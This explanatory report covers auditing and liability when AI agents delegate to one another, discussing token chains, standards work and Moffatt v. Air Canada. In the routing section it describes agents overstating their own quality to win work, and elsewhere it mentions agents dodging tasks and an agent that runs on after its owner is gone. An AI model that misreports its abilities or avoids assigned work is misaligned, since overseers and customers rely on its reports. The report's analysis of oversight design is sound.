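Ordinary logs are often incomplete. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that a log may record a payment without linking it to the user's request or to the approvals and delegations behind it. The paper proposes that the user's software, the agent and any outside service each record their own behaviour, with a shared identifier to connect the records. The service's records are especially useful because they don't depend on the agent's account of what it did. The proposal has separate record types for actions, delegations, changes of authorisation and conversations with users, but none for accepting a task.

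A trace and a set of grants can both be complete even if no agent has accepted the task. Suppose all three of the shop's agents hold signed permission to settle a £60 refund, and the trace includes every handoff between them. The agents pass the request around until it reaches a hop limit. An auditor can establish that each agent held the request and could have paid, but not that any of them had agreed to do so, because the grants permitted payment but did not require it.

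The shop could copy the rule for email servers and keep the sender responsible for a request until the receiver accepts it. An agent's written acceptance would mean little by itself, because a language model might accept every request it receives. The acceptance would mean more if the harness then kept the ticket open in that agent's name until the customer had an answer.

### Naming the user and the agent in one token

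Many online services use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. The program gets a token, a small piece of data, from an authorisation server and presents it with each request. The token is typically signed so that the service can detect any alteration.

An agent could use a token that identifies only the user. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call this impersonation, because the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. Under what they call delegation, the token names both, so the service knows that one is acting for the other. Their standard, also known as RFC 8693, describes how to trade one token for another. When support hands a refund to billing, the exchange could go like this:

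1. Billing receives a token whose subject is the shop's refund department, because the agents act for the shop. The token names support as the current actor.
2. Billing sends this token to the authorisation server with a second token that proves its own identity, and asks for one that the payment system will accept.
3. The server checks whether billing may act for the refund department. If so, it issues a new token with the same subject. Billing is now the current actor, and support appears inside billing's entry as an earlier one.

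The standard allows, but does not require, a server to issue a token that names both the agent and its principal. An organization that wants a record of both therefore has to configure its server to keep one.

### The refund after three handoffs

Suppose the request goes from support to billing, from billing to policy, and from policy back to billing, and each agent exchanges the token it receives. Without its expiry time and other details, the last token would look like this:

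```
{
  "sub": "refund-department",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing",
    "act": {
      "sub": "policy",
      "act": {
        "sub": "billing",
        "act": { "sub": "support" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor in the token is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. From earliest to latest, the holders are support, billing, policy and billing. Billing appears twice with policy in between, which indicates a handoff cycle.

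An actor's name can appear more than once in a delegation record without indicating a cycle. In a message to the OAuth mailing list, Binula, a developer, described an actor that exchanged its own token a second time, for example to use it with a different service. The actor then appeared twice in a row, although no one had delegated anything. Binula also noted that the standard doesn't address whether servers should keep or merge such duplicates. Merging neighbouring duplicates would be harmless in this case, but removing every repeated name would erase the evidence of a cycle.

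The standard also requires a service to consider only the token's main entries and the current actor when deciding whether to allow an action. Earlier actors in the history are "informational only". The payment system therefore can't refuse the refund on the grounds that billing appears twice, or that the request once passed through an agent the shop no longer trusts. The harness could arguably still use the history to count holders or alert an employee, since choosing where a request goes next isn't a decision about access.

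The nested entries identify the actors but don't show what each one had permission to do or why it passed the request on, so an investigator would still need the trace.

### Narrowing authority at each step

An agent that exchanges a token can ask for narrower permissions, but the authorisation server must issue the new token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol that lets agents narrow a token themselves. The token is a chain of signed blocks, and each agent can add blocks but can't remove any. The first block sets the most that anyone in the chain may do. Each agent that delegates adds a block that names the receiver, gives the purpose and can only reduce the permissions. If a block would expand them, the token fails verification.

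For the refund, the chain might look like this:

| Signed by | Receiver | What the receiver may do |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Support | Read orders and refund up to £100, with at most three delegations |
| Support | Billing | Read this order and refund up to £60 |
| Billing | Policy | Read this order |
| Policy | Billing | Read this order |

The billing agent now has the policy agent's ruling but can't pay under the newest block, because policy never had permission to pay and so couldn't pass it on. Billing could use its earlier token if that hasn't expired, but the chain behind the payment would then omit policy's part. Narrowing therefore suits call-and-return better than handoffs. If billing calls policy and waits, it still has its own permission to pay when the ruling arrives. With handoffs, billing would have to give policy a permission it doesn't need so that policy could pass it back.

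The limit of three delegations works as a hop limit. If policy and billing tried to continue the loop, the next block would fail verification at any service that checked the token, even one outside the shop's harness. Prakash's software rejected all 600 simulated attacks, including attempts to exceed such a limit, though Prakash chose the attacks. Each delegation adds less than 400 bytes. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares five designs for recording delegation chains and counts AIP among the two that go furthest in building narrowing into the credential.

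The token exchange standard provides for nested actors, so Prakash's claim that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain is too strong. But the standard doesn't require nested actors, and Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it lacks common rules for preserving and checking the path.

When an agent finishes a task, it can add a completion block with the result and its cost. A full AIP chain shows who authorised an action, which agents it went through, the limits that applied, the outcome, and whether anyone verified it. But an agent signs a block only when it passes a task on or completes it, not when it accepts it. If the refund got stuck, the last block would be policy's delegation to billing.

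Narrow grants of authority can also add up to too much. If the billing and policy agents may each refund £60, a customer could get £120. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent's authority against the organisation's record, reserves the amount against a total limit, and only then issues a single-use credential. In the shop, the first refund would use up the limit for that order.

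### What the receiver agrees to

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking three tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long.

In their example, an agent logs into a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the token had stated that the agent could process only text, the portal could have requested a human review.

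South and colleagues' proposal for chains of agents comes closest to a record of acceptance. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes in ordinary language what the accounting agent may access. The accounting agent replies with its exact interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of a particular dataset. The first agent or the user approves that interpretation, and it goes into the log. The exchange could catch a misunderstanding before any data is shared, but the accounting agent has confirmed only the limits of its authority, not that it will deliver the data. South and colleagues leave open how reliably language models can translate ordinary language into precise permissions.

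*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) proposes sending tasks with delegation contracts. A contract states the task's objective, success criteria, budget and deadline, and what happens if the receiver breaks the terms. In one example, an agent is allowed 6,000 tokens to summarise a report but uses 8,200. The sender's software rejects the result as a violation but keeps the summary, so the sender can still decide to use it.

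These contracts are optional and don't require agreement. A receiver whose software doesn't support them processes the task as usual. The sender checks the deadline and budget when a result arrives, so if nobody worked on a refund, the check would never run unless the sender also had a timer. A contract can also limit further delegation, but Prakash's software doesn't enforce the limit.

Records of how much authority each agent passed on could also be used to divide responsibility. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula for this. Suppose the shop gives support a fraction a₁ of the authority to decide, support passes on a fraction a₂ of that to billing, and billing passes on a₃ of its part to policy. Their shares of responsibility are:

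- support: a₁(1 − a₂)
- billing: a₁a₂(1 − a₃)
- policy: a₁a₂a₃

If a₁ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.5, the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The shares add up to a₁, which is 0.8 here, although Sun states that they always add up to 1. The missing 0.2 could sensibly belong to the shop, which kept that much authority for itself.

A worse problem is that the formula assigns no responsibility to an agent that passes on all its authority. If billing could have settled the refund but handed it to policy to avoid the work, billing would bear no responsibility. Naumov and Tao's dean, who remained responsible after leaving a decision to a committee, seems a better model. Sun's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

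### When agents rate themselves

A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. An agent can therefore exaggerate its quality to attract work from a router that chooses agents by their advertised quality. The "provenance paradox" in Prakash's title is that relying on these claims can produce worse results than choosing agents at random.

Prakash simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest ratings in the group. The router assigned 100 tasks by each of three methods. Prakash then tried the same methods on ten reasoning tasks with three versions of Claude. One was a Claude Haiku model with instructions to answer in only one or two sentences, and it claimed the highest quality. The average results were:

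| How the router chose | Simulated agents (out of 1) | Claude models (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

Routing by self-reported quality did worst in both tests because the router always chose an agent that exaggerated its quality. But the simulation was a best case for verification because the router had access to each agent's true quality. With the real models, verified ratings did no better than random choice, and ten tasks are too few to establish a difference of 0.4 points.

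The paradox also depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. When Prakash varied both, along with the size of the group, self-reported ratings did worse than random choice in 10 of 36 set-ups, mostly those in which at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. The results don't support Prakash's conclusion that the paradox will affect any system that routes by unverified quality, although verified ratings did better than self-reported ones in every set-up.

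Prakash suggests labelling each rating by its source, such as the agent itself, the system's own observations or an outside tester. A router could then ignore what agents report about themselves. This would also help against an agent that understated its quality to avoid work, which the experiment didn't test. But the proposal includes no working system for outside testers to issue ratings.

### Agent identity standards in late 2026

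There is still no settled standard for recording delegation between agents. Much of the work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, but it has no official standing unless a working group adopts it and the IETF later approves it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents and identifies gaps, but doesn't define a new protocol. A working group on software identity has adopted it as the basis for its own draft.

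The OAuth working group has had trouble keeping up with proposals about agents and delegation. At a meeting in June, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts from the previous six months, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Other participants complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. Fletcher argued that agents need a better way to represent delegation than a token's subject and actor entries, and called auditing a gap. The group's proposed new charter, in the IETF's *WG Review*, includes delegation to automated agents that work across several organisations. Kuehlewind and Birkholz have asked the IETF to form a group on auditing, but in September their own proposal was still an individual draft.

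The Linux Foundation hosts the two best-known agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that both standardise how to authenticate the two ends of a connection and set broad permissions, but not how to tie authority to particular operations.

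In July, an IETF meeting in Vienna considered forming a group on agent communication. According to the news site Forkast, participants voted 154 to 51 in favour of a group but 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. The vote wasn't binding. Under the plan in the IETF's meeting slides, identity and authorisation would stay with existing groups, so the new group might not have dealt with delegation chains even if it had been approved.

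In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project will focus on agents inside one organisation, where keeping a complete record is easiest.

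### Where the chain breaks

A single step in a chain can break the record of which agent requested an action. Suppose the shop's agents all use the same secret key to reach an outside payments company. The company's records would show that the shop made a payment, but not which agent requested it. The shop could add its own record of which agent used the key, but the payments company would have to trust that record. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the auditing proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use keys or login cookies instead of OAuth.

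Cancelling a delegation is also difficult. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, an exchange doesn't closely tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling support's token won't necessarily cancel billing's. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plan. If the customer decides to keep the goods, support may drop the request while billing goes ahead with the refund. Short expiry times reduce this risk, as would checking the shop's records just before payment.

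A complete chain can also reveal too much to an outside company, such as which suppliers the shop uses and how it organises its work. Prasad and colleagues therefore propose six versions of the actor chain, including one that discloses every actor, one that discloses some and one that discloses only the current actor. Hiding the earlier actors protects privacy but also hides cycles from the outside company. South and colleagues add that a central identity provider, such as Google, could track an agent's activity across many services. As a reasonable compromise, the shop could keep the full history and give outsiders a reference number that an auditor could use to request it.

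A good record helps only if somebody checks it. Reid and colleagues' warning about agents that assume a request is authorised applies at every step of a chain. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one step doesn't establish permission at the next. For example, an agent that may read a document may not be allowed to send it. They also distinguish information that can inform a decision from authority to make it. If support tells billing that a manager has approved a £400 refund, billing may have reason to look for the approval, but shouldn't treat the message as proof of it. The payment system should refuse the refund unless the token permits that amount, however convincing the message is.

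These checks can show that each agent had permission, but not that the original request was understood correctly. If support misreads a question about a late parcel as a refund request, the shop could issue the refund with a valid signature at every step.

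## Who answers when agents delegate to agents

Suppose the shop refunds a customer who only asked about a late parcel, then takes the money back and leaves the customer overdrawn. An engineer may be able to trace the cause to the support agent's misreading of the request. Deciding who is to blame is harder, because the developer may have tested that agent thoroughly and the billing agent had a valid instruction. The customer can complain to the shop before either question is settled.

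Causing an outcome, being to blame for it and having to answer for it are three different things. When a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the driver caused the damage and is to blame, but in many countries the employer has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. When the billing and policy agents both refuse a valid £60 refund, there may be a responsibility gap between them, but the shop still owes the customer the money.

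Harm can come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive error to find. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend assigning accountability in advance to roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding a culprit afterwards.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied six days after booking the first, but the airline refused to pay.

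In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He decided that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

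Nobody established why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers still found the company at fault for not taking reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, without having to identify the programmer, supplier or software behind the mistake.

Business Law Today notes that the Moffatt decision did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case involved one chatbot, not a chain of agents. Its reasoning would extend easily to a support agent that repeats a wrong ruling from the shop's policy agent, since both are part of the shop's service. It is less helpful if the customer's own agent misreads a correct answer.

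### Five candidates

At least five parties could have to answer for what a chain of agents does:

| Party | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the goal and may give careless or dishonest instructions | Usually can't see or control the later agents |
| Deploying organisation | Chooses to use agents, sets their permissions and profits from them | May be unable to inspect a supplier's agent or model |
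| Agent developer | Writes the instructions and decides which agents can hand work to which | Doesn't control how the deployer uses or changes the agents |
| Model provider | Can correct a tendency that affects every agent built on the model | Doesn't know each shop's rules or who its customers are |
| Platform | May run the harness, keep the logs and be able to stop a run | Often can't tell whether a particular action is right |

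The deploying organisation seems the best party for an injured customer to approach first, because the customer knows who it is and it can change the agents' permissions or stop using them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, likewise advises that organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for the agents' actions. The user is a better party to approach when the harm comes from the user's own instruction, for example if a customer tells a personal agent to submit a false claim.

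If the developer's conflicting instructions caused the loss, the shop could pay the customer first and then recover the money from the developer. In the January 2026 version of its framework, IMDA advised organisations to settle obligations with outside suppliers by contract, including performance guarantees, security and data protection. It also advised them to reconsider whether they could accept the risk of the deployment if the contract left gaps.

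Tomašev and colleagues apply the same idea to longer chains. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. B must therefore check C's work and answer to A for it, and can then seek compensation from C. Since B chose C, it is reasonable for B to bear the loss if C can't pay. They also suggest that an agent taking on a task should put up a financial stake, which it would lose if an adjudicator found that it had failed.

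This arrangement suits chains that cross company boundaries, because the shop can't usefully sue its own billing agent, and any stake that agent put up would be the shop's money. Contracts also don't protect outsiders. If the billing agent mistakenly debits a stranger's account, the stranger has no contract with anyone in the chain and has to rely on general law.

### Instructions that nobody questions

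A delegation chain can do harm even when every agent stays within its permissions. Tomašev and colleagues explain this with the zone of indifference, a concept from research on human organisations. It is the range of instructions that people carry out without critical thought once they have accepted an authority. They argue that safety training and system instructions define this zone for current AI models.

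When an instruction passes through more agents, a small change in its meaning has more chances to grow. Suppose a manager asks the support agent to clear the backlog of refund requests by tonight. The support agent tells the billing agent to close every open request by midnight. The billing agent then tells a payments agent to reject whatever it can't verify in time. No agent has broken a rule, but the shop has refused hundreds of valid claims, which the manager never wanted.

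Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in context that they should challenge it or ask a person to verify it. The researchers call this "dynamic cognitive friction". They recommend little friction for routine tasks and more when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, because people who receive constant alerts start approving them by default.

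An agent can't ask about an ambiguity it doesn't notice, and the payments agent might see nothing odd about an order to reject unverified requests. A fixed rule would be more dependable here, such as requiring a person's approval before any agent rejects more than twenty requests at once.

### Take responsibility or stop

In a long chain, it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect the user to check a distant sub-agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, points set by contract at which an agent must do one of two things:

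1. Take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the sub-agents' failures.
2. Stop, and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

Suppose a customer's travel assistant uses a booking agent, which is about to have an unfamiliar payment agent buy a non-refundable ticket. At a firebreak before the purchase, the booking company would either guarantee the payment agent's work or return the request to the customer. If the company guaranteed the work and the payment agent bought the wrong ticket, the customer wouldn't have to find out who ran the payment agent. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

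An agent has no money of its own, so the first option means that a company has agreed to pay. The company could set a rule in ordinary code, such as guaranteeing purchases up to £100 and stopping for anything larger, rather than let a language model make that commitment freely.

The second option can also fail. If nobody is available to answer, the task waits indefinitely. A company could also avoid liability by having its agents pass every difficult decision to the user, who would click "approve" without being able to judge it.

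### The person who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Tomašev and colleagues, citing Elish, warn against adding human experts to delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

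For example, the shop might require an employee to approve every refund. If the agents send 600 requests in an eight-hour day, the employee has 48 seconds for each one, even without a break. That is too little time to read a long trace or check the customer's records. When a fraudster gets paid, the log will contain the employee's approval, and the shop may treat the approval as the cause.

A human check can still be worthwhile if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to change the result. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload, and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when requests exceed that limit. They also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors and giving them the power to stop agents and reverse actions. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors under normal workloads, the shop has good evidence that the problem is the approval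 step rather than one careless employee.

Dayos, one of the companies in IMDA's case studies, scores each type of IT request before automating it, based on the harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. An engineer who approves only the middle group is more likely to have time to think about each request.

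Thompson's named overseer, who can change a bad rule, is in a very different position from the employee with 48 seconds.

### What the EU and Singapore require

The European Union has no liability law specifically for chains of AI agents, but several general laws apply. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to a rule about delegation. Under Article 28, a company that processes personal data for a client needs the client's written authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor, and it remains fully liable to the client if the subcontractor fails to meet its data protection obligations. A firebreak lets an agent choose between asking for authority and accepting liability, whereas Article 28 requires a company to do both. These duties fall on companies, so they don't divide responsibility among agents that all belong to one shop.

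Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists the French and Spanish data protection authorities among the regulators that have now commented on AI agents.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one if the claimant shows it is likely. This could help someone who was injured by a chain of agents and can't identify the faulty one. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so it wouldn't help a customer whose only loss is a missing refund. It also mainly targets manufacturers, not the businesses that use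 their products.

Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that deploy high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This partly guards against moral crumple zones, though an ordinary refund system probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act relies on regulators and fines, and doesn't itself give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

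Singapore's framework, which IMDA last updated in June 2026, is guidance rather than a liability law, but it addresses agents much more directly than the EU laws do. It recommends that every agent have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and that its authority be limited and, by default, non-transferable. People shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. If an agent is tied to a supervising agent, someone must still answer for the supervising agent, so the chain of supervision has to end with a person or department.

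IMDA also gives an example of how an organisation could divide the work internally. Leaders would decide what agents may be used for, and product teams would build, test and monitor them. In the shop, the product team would answer for instructions that make the billing and policy agents pass a request back and forth, and the leaders would answer for approving the system without naming anyone to take over stuck requests.

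### Strict liability or fault

Strict liability makes a deployer pay for the harm its agents cause even if it took reasonable care, whereas a fault-based rule makes it pay only if it was careless. Moffatt's claim was fault-based and required a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss.

The two rules can give a shop different reasons to be careful. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of causing a customer to lose £1,000, an expected loss of £10. A check that costs the shop £4 per request would cut the risk to 0.4%, leaving an expected loss of £4. The check saves £6 of harm for £4, so a court would consider it careless to omit it. The shop's expected cost per request is:

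| Rule | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | £10 | £8 |
| Fault, if the court can tell whether the shop made the check | £10 | £4 |
| Fault, if it can't tell and the customer must prove carelessness | £0 | £4 |

The shop has a reason to make the check in the first two cases but not in the third. A fault-based rule therefore works well only if courts can find out what precautions a company took. That is hard when several agents share a task and the company holds the only logs.

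Strict liability also affects whether the shop uses agents. Suppose agents save the shop £7 per request compared with human clerks who never make this mistake. Under strict liability, the agents cost the shop £8 with the check, so it keeps the clerks. Under a fault-based rule that works perfectly, they cost the shop £4, so it switches to agents even though the total cost, including the customers' losses, exceeds the saving.

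But clerks make mistakes too, which is a serious argument against applying strict liability only to agents. If a shop had to pay for every harmful mistake by an agent but only for careless ones by a clerk, it might keep its clerks even when agents were safer. Strict liability also makes the deployer pay for faults in a model it can't inspect. In theory the deployer could recover the money from the model provider, but a small shop has little power to negotiate a contract that allows this.

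A compromise would keep the fault-based rule but require the deployer to prove that it took care. The decision in Moffatt came close to this in practice. Rivers pointed out that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust its bereavement page more than its chatbot. The airline also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. Under this rule, a company with poor records would tend to lose, which would give it a reason to keep good ones.

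Strict liability seems preferable for harm to customers and strangers who have little chance of proving fault, provided that the law treats similar mistakes by human staff similarly. Fault makes more sense for dividing the cost between companies in the chain, because they can negotiate contracts and demand one another's logs. This argument is based on incentives, and companies might not respond as expected. For example, they might add a human approver to take the blame.

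### Where nobody can act

Either rule needs a defendant whom the victim can find. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers according to how much governance the agents have in common:

| Tier | Who can act | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation can set permissions, keep complete logs, name an owner for each agent and shut agents down | Some problems need wider effort, such as keeping models' reasoning readable |
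| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Each controls its own agents, and the group or a marketplace can set rules on identity, shared logs, liability and disputes | No participant can inspect the others' agents or reverse a completed deal alone |
| Open environments: agents meet with no common authority | Each organisation can restrict its own agents, and volunteers can adopt common standards | Nobody can make every agent carry an identity or shut down agents across the whole network |

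In one example of the federated tier, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, somebody realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A fresh check before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to withdraw.

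An organisation can move between tiers without intending to. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation's tier results from its own deployment decisions, but they warn that a customer may use an agent to contact a service designed for people. The shop's three agents would then be dealing with a fourth that the shop doesn't govern. If that customer hasn't reliably agreed to the shop's terms, the shop is operating in an open environment.

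In open environments, an agent that breaks a promise can return under another name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to the number of people who might answer for them. This doesn't prove that most of the identities were deceptive, since one person can run many agents.

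Technical standards for verifiable identities already exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards organisation may be best placed to arrange this, and report that none has taken it on. There is also no body that can coordinate a halt when a failure spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other companies' agents.

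The hardest case is an agent with no accountable principal, perhaps because it kept running after its owner disappeared. Reid and colleagues leave the question of legal personhood for such agents to lawmakers and legal scholars. Personhood would let a victim sue the agent, but that would help little unless the agent had money or insurance. Until the law is settled, the shop's safest course is to refuse irreversible transactions with any agent whose principal it can't identify.
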